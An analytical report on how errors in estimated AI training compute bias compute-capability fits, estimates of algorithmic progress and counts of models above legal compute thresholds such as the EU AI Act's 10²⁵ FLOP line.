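Mertens and colleagues used their coefficients to explain how the best score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Their figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, is almost certainly too high because it probably counts inactive parameters.

The table shows their result recalculated with two compute values for GPT-4.5, 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP, which is slightly above the range that the hardware evidence supports best, and Epoch AI's recorded value. The coefficients stay the same, so a lower compute estimate reduces the scaling row and raises the model effect correspondingly.

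| Contribution to the gain in log-odds | Published, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's record, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published version, scaling explains more than the entire gain, which requires GPT-4.5 to be relatively inefficient. The model effect of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 was about 50 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. If GPT-4.5's training compute was instead 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP, that factor falls to four and scaling explains about 80% of the gain. Scaling is still by far the largest contribution, but it no longer accounts for the whole gain.

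Mertens and colleagues report that scaling's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%, and conclude that frontier performance is becoming more dependent on compute. Both percentages can be reproduced by measuring compute from a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the same starting point, but with GPT-4.5's training compute set at 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP, the second share is 78%, so there is almost no rise.

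The slope is also uncertain. At the lower compute figure, scaling contributes 2.6 and again explains everything if attenuation has reduced a true slope of 1.0 to 0.789. If the upper-half slope of 0.467 applies to the whole range, scaling contributes 1.2, or about half. These calculations change only the scaling row, while a proper refit would change the other coefficients too.

### The refit without the guesses

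Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from the *Models Table*, leaving 793 models. They report that the main patterns remained and that scaling was still the dominant source of progress at the frontier. The slope barely changed and is now about 0.79 in log-odds per order of magnitude of compute, since 1.9 orders of magnitude contribute 1.5 in the new comparison.

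This shows that the guesses don't drive the overall slope, as expected when they make up 2% of the sample. It provides little evidence about the slope among the largest models.

The frontier result also relies on a compute estimate that appears to be 18 times too high. Without GPT-4.5, the best model is DeepSeek V3, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²⁴·⁵, with the active parameter count and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with the total count, which matches the recorded figure.

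With the active count, scaling contributes only about 0.5 to the gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, compared with the published 1.5. The two models' scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply a total gain of 1.8, so scaling accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain rather than most of it. (The paper's table gives a total of 2.5, which seems to be left over from the GPT-4.5 comparison.) DeepSeek V3 already scores higher than the full-sample equation predicts from its recorded compute, so correcting the compute figure makes the model look even more efficient.

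So removing closed models with doubtful compute estimates doesn't make this result reliable. DeepSeek V3's developer disclosed everything needed to estimate the model's compute accurately, but the estimate was still wrong, apparently because it used the wrong parameter count. A filter based on confidence or disclosure would not have caught this error.

Measurement error could also distort the comparison of developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek turns compute into performance 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft 60 times. If compute is also overestimated for DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models, its factor is too low. Microsoft's may be too high because its Phi models were trained on synthetic data, and 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate that data.

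### How much of the 41-fold spread is error?

Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same performance. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons. Errors in recorded compute would produce the same pattern, because a model whose compute is overestimated looks inefficient.

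If the efficiencies follow a normal distribution on the log scale, a 41-fold gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. That is almost the same size as a Likely-grade error, so error could explain nearly the whole spread if every figure were that uncertain, but most aren't. The table shows how much of the gap remains under different assumptions, if all 16 guessed models are among the 122 from major developers.

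| Error in the 16 guessed figures | Error in the other 106 | Share of variance due to error | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.13 | 16% | 30-fold |
| 0.91 | 0.13 | 31% | 22-fold |
| 0.91 | 0.29 | 46% | 15-fold |

These estimates treat the errors as independent and ignore their effect on the fitted slope. They also probably overstate how much error affects the gap, because the worst errors are concentrated in 13% of the models and would mostly stretch the tails beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles. An error shared by all of one developer's models would change the estimated developer effect instead.

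Much of the spread is probably real. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult maths problems, the gap grew to 186-fold. The compute figures were largely the same, so their errors should contribute about as much as before, in orders of magnitude. Even if these errors explained all the variation on MMLU-Pro, they could explain only about half of it on MATH Level 5.

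Models built from the same base model are a more direct check, since any error in the base model's compute affects them all equally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports an extreme case in which one model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with that base scored 8%. Pretraining compute can't explain that difference, though overfitting to the benchmark or leaked questions might.

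### Fitting the upper boundary

*Prescriptive Scaling* fits the best performance that developers can reliably achieve with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. For each benchmark, it estimates the score that 98% of models with the same pretraining compute fall below. The curve is

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀ C),

where σ is the standard S-shaped function, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, and L is the distance from there to the top. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the upper edge of the points.

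The study divides open models from a public leaderboard into four periods. It fits a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models in one period, then tests it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. The exceptions were MATH Level 5, where newer models often scored above the older curve, and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, which tests instruction following.

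Using compute improves this prediction somewhat. Across all the tests, the average prediction loss was 21% lower with the S-shaped curve than with a constant that ignored compute.

Errors in compute affect a boundary differently from an average. A model whose compute is underestimated is plotted too far to the left, so its score looks exceptionally good for its compute, and a boundary fit gives extra weight to such models. In the running example, with a true slope of 0.50, a compute spread of 0.95 and Likely-grade classical error, the true boundary at one order of magnitude below average compute is a score of 58%, but the fitted boundary would be 65%. A developer with a small compute budget would therefore expect too high a score. The fitted boundary would be about right one order of magnitude above the average and too low beyond that.

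This bias is probably small for the leaderboard models, because most are built on open models with known parameter counts and published training details. The small number of compute figures is a bigger concern. In the last period, 1,115 of the models came from 17 base models, and 197 of them from Llama 3 8B. An error in one base model's compute would shift all its derivatives together. The study tests whether its results change with the smoothing and regularisation settings, but not whether they change with the compute figures.

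A second regression in the study avoids these errors by using the number of parameters, which is known almost exactly for open models. In this regression, small models have nearly caught up with larger ones on MATH Level 5 but not on MMLU-Pro. By the end of the data, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters was 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro. The advantage of larger models on MMLU-Pro was also greater at the end of the data than at the beginning, which is further evidence against a general decline in the value of scale, although larger models may also differ in training data.

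The results for closed models are weaker. The boundary rises clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but does not rise on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, a maths competition. Compute error could hide a relation in such a small sample, but if largely the same models were tested on each benchmark, it should weaken the relation about equally on all three. The difference therefore probably has another cause, such as training aimed at maths. The GPQA result may also be partly circular if the data include compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from GPQA scores.

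### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress are more vulnerable to compute error than estimates of the slope, because they divide the effect of time by the effect of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. Their starting equation is

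L = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β.

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. N_eff and D_eff are the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens, which grow exponentially as methods improve. For example, if β_year is the yearly effect of better methods on the data term, effective data grows at a yearly rate of β_year ÷ β.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. Its parameter counts (N) and dataset sizes (D) come mostly from published papers, so their errors should be modest. Classical error in either N or D alone would shrink that variable's exponent and make progress look too fast. With errors in both, the direction of the bias is harder to predict.

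*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different objection that would apply even if every figure were exact. Developers know something about the quality of their own algorithms when they decide how much data and compute to use. A company with better algorithms might scale up more because it also has better data engineers, or scale up less because it can win without it. The regression has no measure of algorithm quality, so its estimate of the effect of scale includes part of the effect of quality.

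If companies with better algorithms use more data, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress. Whitfill tested this on simulated results with the actual dataset sizes and dates, setting true progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and algorithm quality lowered the average estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. Whitfill acknowledges that the exact numbers depend on how much algorithm quality varies.

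Selection bias and measurement error can occur together. In a linear fit that includes release date, let v be the variance of true log compute that the date doesn't predict, σ²(u) the error variance, and c the covariance between compute and efficiency, with both measured in orders of magnitude. The slope then approaches

β × (v + c) ÷ (v + σ²(u)).

Measurement error always flattens the slope because it enlarges the denominator, while selection changes the numerator and can flatten or steepen it. In the earlier example with release date, Likely-grade error alone reduced the slope to 55% of its true value. A correlation of 0.5 between compute and efficiency would raise that to 88%, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 23%.

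Better compute figures, or a second independent estimate of each model's compute, would help with the measurement error but leave the selection bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments, or finding an outside influence that changes how much compute developers use without affecting their algorithms. Such an influence would correct for both problems, provided it was also unrelated to the errors in the estimates.

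Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate was about 0.04, so progress might be overstated by a factor of nine. Measurement error alone probably could not cause this gap, because the errors would have to be almost three times as large as the true spread in dataset size.

The factor of nine is probably also too high because the experiments allowed for the remaining loss E, while the preferred 2024 model set it to zero. If the data term makes up only a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 will look like 0.037 when E is left out. Leaving out E would also shrink the yearly effect, so the ratio between that effect and the exponent could stay about right. Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their doubling times.

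Experiments suggest that the rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer methods with LSTMs, an older type of language model. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the total efficiency gain was only about 7.9-fold. The gains were much larger with more compute, and at 2023 compute levels the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of them on a log scale. A regression that assumes the same yearly gain at every scale will therefore mix the effects of time and compute, even with perfect data.

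More recent estimates are higher and equally fragile. Using combined benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain per year, with values from 4 to 20 depending on which Llama family supplies the slope. The compute data behind the slope are well documented, but the yearly trend depends on figures for leading models. If trackers understated the newest models' compute by an additional factor of two each year, perhaps because they missed more and more reinforcement learning, the true gain would be threefold per year.

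The estimate is higher, at ninefold, when it is based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Some of that difference may be measurement error, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to be counted among the most efficient.

Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress between their first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold per year. If the slope were 1.0 instead of 0.789, the same period effect would be equivalent to a 4.9-fold increase. Among the major developers alone, the estimate is 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

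### Does any study model the error?

No published compute–capability fit appears to treat true compute as unknown and include the size of its error in the model. Mertens and colleagues come closest by dropping the estimates they trust least, but they still treat the remaining figures as exact in the regression. Ho and colleagues put error bars on their capability scores, and *Prescriptive Scaling* varies its fitting settings, but neither accounts for uncertainty in compute.

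*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which includes an early discussion of the problem, estimates how strongly performance responds to compute and other inputs. It warns that approximations in the compute figures may bias the estimated effect of compute downward. It also notes that recorded compute leaves out experiments such as the search for good training settings. This omission doesn't bias the estimates if the omitted fraction is the same for every model, but it was unclear whether larger training runs need proportionally more experimentation.

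The same discussion covers a bias in the other direction. Developers probably put more effort into optimising their largest runs, so those runs may be more efficient as well as larger. Because of this positive selection, which Whitfill later described, correcting a slope for attenuation alone could make it too steep.

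## What does the uncertainty mean for legal compute thresholds?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties or presumes they apply. These duties depend on the compute a developer actually used, so a tracker's estimate has no legal force. Outsiders still need estimates to notice when a developer fails to report a model it should have reported, to predict how many models a law will cover, and to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

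### The current thresholds

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

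The Act's 2026 revision left the threshold at 10²⁵. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which took effect on 27 July and, among other changes, postpones duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated version that marks amended passages, marks none here and still gives 10²⁵. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. But the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, lists evaluations and cyber risk among the panel's topics and mentions no plan for such a change.

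The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model can exceed this threshold without being general-purpose, for example if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech.

US state laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027), set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test reduces the harm from a wrong compute figure, since a small company just over the threshold avoids the heavier duties.

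A model's estimated compute can fall above or below a threshold depending on the utilisation assumed, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. To justify the 10²³ FLOP indicator, the Commission estimated the compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters. One was an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the indicator. At 30% utilisation, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below it.

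### What the EU asks of providers

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may estimate its training compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider should make this estimate before the main pretraining run begins, because it has to plan the hardware by then. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total, including any training after release. The Commission regards everything the provider does after the start of pretraining as work on the same model, so a model can pass the threshold months after release.

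The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a 30% margin of error, the true value could be from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second digit adds little information.

A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safety measures, because a model with good safeguards still counts as posing systemic risk. It can submit benchmark results or forecasts of them, including forecasts "based on scaling analyses". Compute–capability fits could therefore become evidence in a legal dispute, though a provider would presumably use its own controlled experiments instead of a tracker's data.

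The Commission can also correct errors in the other direction by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

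### Is a particular model over the line?

A provider that estimates its training compute to within 30% will rarely be unsure whether a model exceeds a threshold, but a tracker often will be. The table shows which estimates are too uncertain to place a model above or below the EU's threshold, assuming the true value is within the stated margin.

| Source of the estimate | Margin | Estimates that could be on either side of 10²⁵ FLOP |
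|---|---|---|
| Provider | 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tracker, Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Tracker, Likely | Factor of 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Tracker, Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The range for a Speculative estimate is so wide that it includes most of the models anyone would want to check.

A probability is more informative than a range. If C is the recorded compute, T the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude, then

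P(true compute > T) = Φ((log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T) ÷ σ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The formula assumes Berkson error, in which the true value is scattered around the recorded one.

Epoch AI records Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure Speculative, so σ is about 0.91. The log of the recorded value is 26.18. Against the American threshold the calculation is

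Φ((26.18 − 26) ÷ 0.91) = Φ(0.19) = 58%.

The probability that the model's training compute exceeded the European threshold is Φ(1.29), or 90%. The probability that it exceeded the American threshold is only slightly above 50%, even though the recorded figure is 50% higher than that threshold.

Epoch AI also gave Opus 4 a narrower probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is a 90% interval, the chance that Opus 4 is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ is almost 100%, but the chance that it is above the American threshold of 10²⁶ is even, because the range is centred there on a log scale.

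Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimated at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is closer to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's range of a factor of three either way gives a 97% chance that the model is above it, but that range is based on a vague remark about cost. If the estimate instead has the error of a "Likely" grade, the chance is 81%, and with the error of a "Speculative" grade it is 72%. A regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic about the model on any of these figures, but 72% would be a poor basis for an accusation.

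The choice of estimate can matter more than its error bar. GPT-4.5's recorded compute of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was probably inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested that method and found an error of 0.43 orders of magnitude, which implies a 33% chance that the model exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware evidence, centred on 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, implies a 98% chance. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded the threshold, even though its recorded compute is below it.

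### Counting the models above a line

The easiest way to count models above a compute threshold is to count those whose recorded compute exceeds it. Another way is to add up each model's probability of being above it. The two methods can give quite different totals.

Suppose a tracker records ten models at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and four at 2 × 10²⁵, all with Likely-grade errors. Going by the recorded values, four models are above the 10²⁵ threshold. But each of the ten smaller models has a 31% chance of being above it, and each of the four larger ones has a 69% chance, so the expected count is 5.9. It is higher than four because more models are recorded just below the threshold than just above it.

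If the errors are independent, the number of models over the line has a standard deviation of 1.7. Shared errors make that number much less certain. In the extreme case where all fourteen estimates are wrong by the same factor, there is a 31% chance that every model is over the line, a 31% chance that none is, and a 38% chance that the recorded values put all fourteen on the correct side. The expected number over the line is still 5.9.

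Which method is better depends on the type of error. Suppose models become r times rarer with each order of magnitude of compute. Classical error moves some models up across the line and others down, but more start below it, so more move up. The number of recorded values above the line is then too high by a factor of

exp[½(σ ln r)²].

Astronomers call this Eddington bias. Errors in measured brightness inflate their counts of bright stars in the same way. Epoch AI's counts give a rough estimate of r for AI models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists at least 324 models as likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's list from about the same time had 33 above 10²⁵. The count falls about tenfold over two orders of magnitude, so r is about 3.

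The table shows what the two methods would report if 100 models were really above the line.

| Error | Recorded values, classical error | Summed probabilities, classical error | Recorded values, Berkson error | Summed probabilities, Berkson error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 105 | 111 | 95 | 100 |
| Likely | 125 | 157 | 80 | 100 |
| Speculative | 165 | 272 | 61 | 100 |

If the estimates are true best guesses, summing the probabilities gives the right count and counting recorded values gives too few. If the errors are classical, counting recorded values gives too many, and summing the probabilities overcounts further because it adds the error a second time. A researcher who doesn't know which type of error dominates could report both counts.

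The bias is larger near the frontier, where the number of models falls faster as compute rises. In 2025, 33 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP but only a few were above 10²⁶, so r, the factor by which the count falls when the threshold rises tenfold, was closer to 10 in that range. Classical errors of the size implied by a "Likely" grade would inflate a count there by a factor of 2.7.

The rarity of larger models also lowers the odds that a single model is above the threshold. If the error in the Claude Opus 4 figure is classical and the model is a random draw from a population with r = 3, its chance of being above 10²⁶ falls from 58% to 21%. That 21% is too low, because Opus 4 was a leading developer's largest model, not a random draw. The right comparison group is other flagship models from the same period, but too few have known compute to determine how their compute is distributed.

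By contrast, a count of recorded values is too low if it leaves out models that have no recorded value but are above the threshold. If each of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out had a one-in-five chance of being above 10²⁵ FLOP, they would add four or five models to the expected count.

### Forecasts of the count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 of them above 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). The number of new models over each threshold also grows every year, so a regulator's workload would increase even if the law did not change.

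Epoch AI's median projection is 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The two forecasts are roughly compatible, though they count somewhat different things. Epoch AI includes only notable models with a new training run, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3, as one model. The Commission takes a similar view of what a single model is, but the notability rule excludes many models that a law would cover. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP were notable.

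The shaded bands on Epoch AI's charts are 80% intervals, but they leave out much of the uncertainty. They include uncertainty about the price and performance of hardware, the length of training runs, and how compute is distributed across models. They hold fixed developers' investment in the largest run, the total number of models released each year, and the number near the frontier. Epoch AI varies those three inputs in separate scenarios, which give a range of 61 to 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030.

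The six inputs don't include error in past compute figures. This error probably matters less than uncertainty about future investment, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of about 300 by 2030. But it affects the starting point, because the projection uses the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run. Epoch AI found that using distributions from different years could change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two, and some of that variation may come from errors in the compute estimates.

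### Setting a line from a fitted curve

Lawmakers might want a threshold that matches a chosen capability, such as a score of 75% on some test of dangerous knowledge. They could take a compute–capability fit and read it backwards:

log₁₀ T = 24 + (target log-odds − 0.09) ÷ 0.50.

On the line for the five invented models, a score of 75% (log-odds of 1.10) gives a threshold of almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP.

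The estimated threshold depends heavily on the slope, because the target is usually far from the middle of the data. Suppose researchers have exact compute figures for 20 models, with the same spread and scatter as the wide group in the earlier examples. The 95% interval for the slope would be about 0.30 to 0.70, and the threshold could range from 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 200 models, the range would narrow to between 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both ranges ignore uncertainty in the height of the line, which would widen them.

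Real fits can be just as uncertain. Mertens and colleagues' fit to 809 models has a slope of 0.789, which implies that raising a score from 50% to 73% takes about 18 times as much compute. Across the slope's 95% interval, that multiple ranges from 7 to about 270.

Measurement error also biases the compute–capability fit. If the compute figures have Likely-grade classical errors, the slope shrinks from 0.50 to 0.35 and the threshold for a 75% score rises from 10²⁶ to 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law applies to the compute a provider actually used, so lawmakers who relied on the flattened line would set the threshold about seven times too high. Models trained with between 10²⁶ and 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then escape it, even though they score at least 75% on average. The flattened line can still be the right one for predicting a score from another tracker's compute estimate.

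Models also scatter around the fitted line. Even if the line were exactly right, only half the models trained at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 75%. Some models reach it with far less compute because their developers are more efficient. For each size of error in the data, the table gives the compute at which a researcher would estimate that 5%, 50% and 95% of models reach 75%.

| Error in the compute figures | Fitted slope | 5% of models reach 75% | 50% reach it | 95% reach it |
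|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Confident | 0.46 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Likely | 0.35 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |

Even with exact compute figures, the range from 5% to 95% spans a factor of about 430. Better measurement can't narrow it, because it comes from real differences between models.

The 5% column hardly changes, while the middle column changes by a factor of seven. Error flattens the fitted line, which raises the estimated threshold, but it also adds scatter, which lowers the compute at which the first models reach the target. The two effects nearly cancel here, partly by chance, and would cancel less closely with a different target or spread. Still, the result suggests that uncertain data may be more useful for deciding at what level of compute to start looking for dangerous models than for finding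 the level at which a typical model becomes dangerous.

### A first filter or a bad proxy?

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way to decide which models to examine. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, argued with Leonie Koessler in 2024 that training compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, can be calculated before training, and can be checked by outsiders. They thought crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than compute, should determine what safety measures a developer must take.

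In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody knows enough about which abilities appear at which scale to justify a fixed threshold. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer ones that adjust over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

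In the published fits, more compute tends to produce higher scores, which is enough for a threshold to work as a rough filter. But Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among major developers' models. After plausible allowances for error, the spread is still at least 15-fold, which is more than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. At either threshold, capable models could therefore fall below the line and weak ones above it.

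A joint article by Epoch AI and writers for Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter makes three objections that would apply even if every compute figure were exact.

Some training improves a model much more per FLOP than other training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 48%, although o1 probably needed less than 10% more training compute. On Denain's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase, a 29-point gain would take about 260 times as much. The comparison isn't completely fair, because o1 also uses more computation when it answers and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it was built on GPT-4o. But a simple total of training compute probably can't capture a difference that large.

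Another objection is that the total leaves out some of the compute that matters. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU excludes the compute used to train teachers and reward models, so a provider can report its total accurately and still have a model far more capable than that total would imply.

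Third, users rarely interact with a bare model. A coding assistant with access to files and other tools can do much more than the same model in a plain chat window, without any extra training compute.

Despite these objections, the article doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest runs. The last reason is the weakest. If reinforcement learning keeps producing large gains from little compute, a threshold could miss the models it is supposed to find, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that.

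### Should the line move?

There are good reasons to move a threshold, but they point in opposite directions.

A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain capability should fall as methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP should be between 6.7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. Part of the uncertainty in that range comes from measurement error.

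A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise over time. Training compute for the largest runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate the threshold would have to increase almost a hundredfold in three years.

The EU has mostly chosen the second aim. The Commission states that the bar for "high-impact capabilities" will change as models improve. But the presumption stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until the Commission amends it, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 46 times that much in early 2025. A growing number of models will therefore exceed the threshold without being near the frontier, and their providers will have to use the rebuttal procedure to argue this.

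Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed capability is too difficult when algorithms keep improving. One way is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much more stable number than they forecast for fixed thresholds.

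A relative threshold is also vulnerable to measurement error, because it depends on the compute of a single model. If regulators took that figure from a tracker, they would tend to pick the model whose compute was most overestimated. Suppose ten leading models all used the same compute and the estimates have independent Confident-grade errors. The largest estimate would typically be 2.8 times too high, and so would the threshold. With Likely-grade errors, it would be almost nine times too high. Regulators could nearly eliminate this problem by using the figures that providers report to them. Tying the threshold to the median of the top ten would also help, because one bad estimate can't move a median very far.

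A moving threshold is also harder for developers to plan around. A company that starts a run just above the threshold might finish below it because a competitor released a larger model. A fixed threshold, reviewed yearly, would be less elegant but easier to follow.

### Missing a model or including one too many

How to handle uncertain cases depends on which mistake is worse. Let M be the cost of missing a model that should be covered and I the cost of including one that shouldn't be. It is worth checking a model if its probability of being above the line is greater than

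I ÷ (I + M).

If missing a model is nine times as bad as including one unnecessarily, a regulator should check any model with at least a 10% chance of exceeding the legal threshold. The screening line for estimated compute should therefore be lower than the legal threshold, by an amount that depends on how accurate the estimates are. The table shows the screening line for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that models become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in training compute, and it treats the provider's 30% margin as a 90% interval.

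| Source of the estimate | σ | Screening line (FLOP) | Models to check for each one above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.08 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| Tracker, Confident | 0.29 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| Tracker, Likely | 0.61 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Tracker, Speculative | 0.91 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 |

A lower screening line makes sense if the developers of the extra models are only asked for a compute figure, but much less sense if they immediately face the full set of duties. The burden of including a model depends on what the law requires, so the same uncertainty can justify a low line for reporting and a high one for safety testing.

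Requiring developers to disclose training compute is probably the easiest improvement. They already have the records, and the first and last rows of the table show how much unnecessary checking their figures would avoid. However, EU providers currently report to the Commission and not to the public, which helps the regulator but leaves trackers, and everyone who fits lines to their data, with the same estimates as before.

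A regulator also needs a way to check the compute that providers report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the operation count with the hardware estimate, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The comparison can catch large errors but not small ones. In their own comparison, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the EU's 30% margin. If each method has an independent error of 0.13 orders of magnitude, the two will differ by up to a factor of 2.3 in 95% of cases where the provider reports honestly. A provider that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴ might easily pass this check. To catch an error of that size, a regulator would have to ask for chip logs and the actual utilisation.

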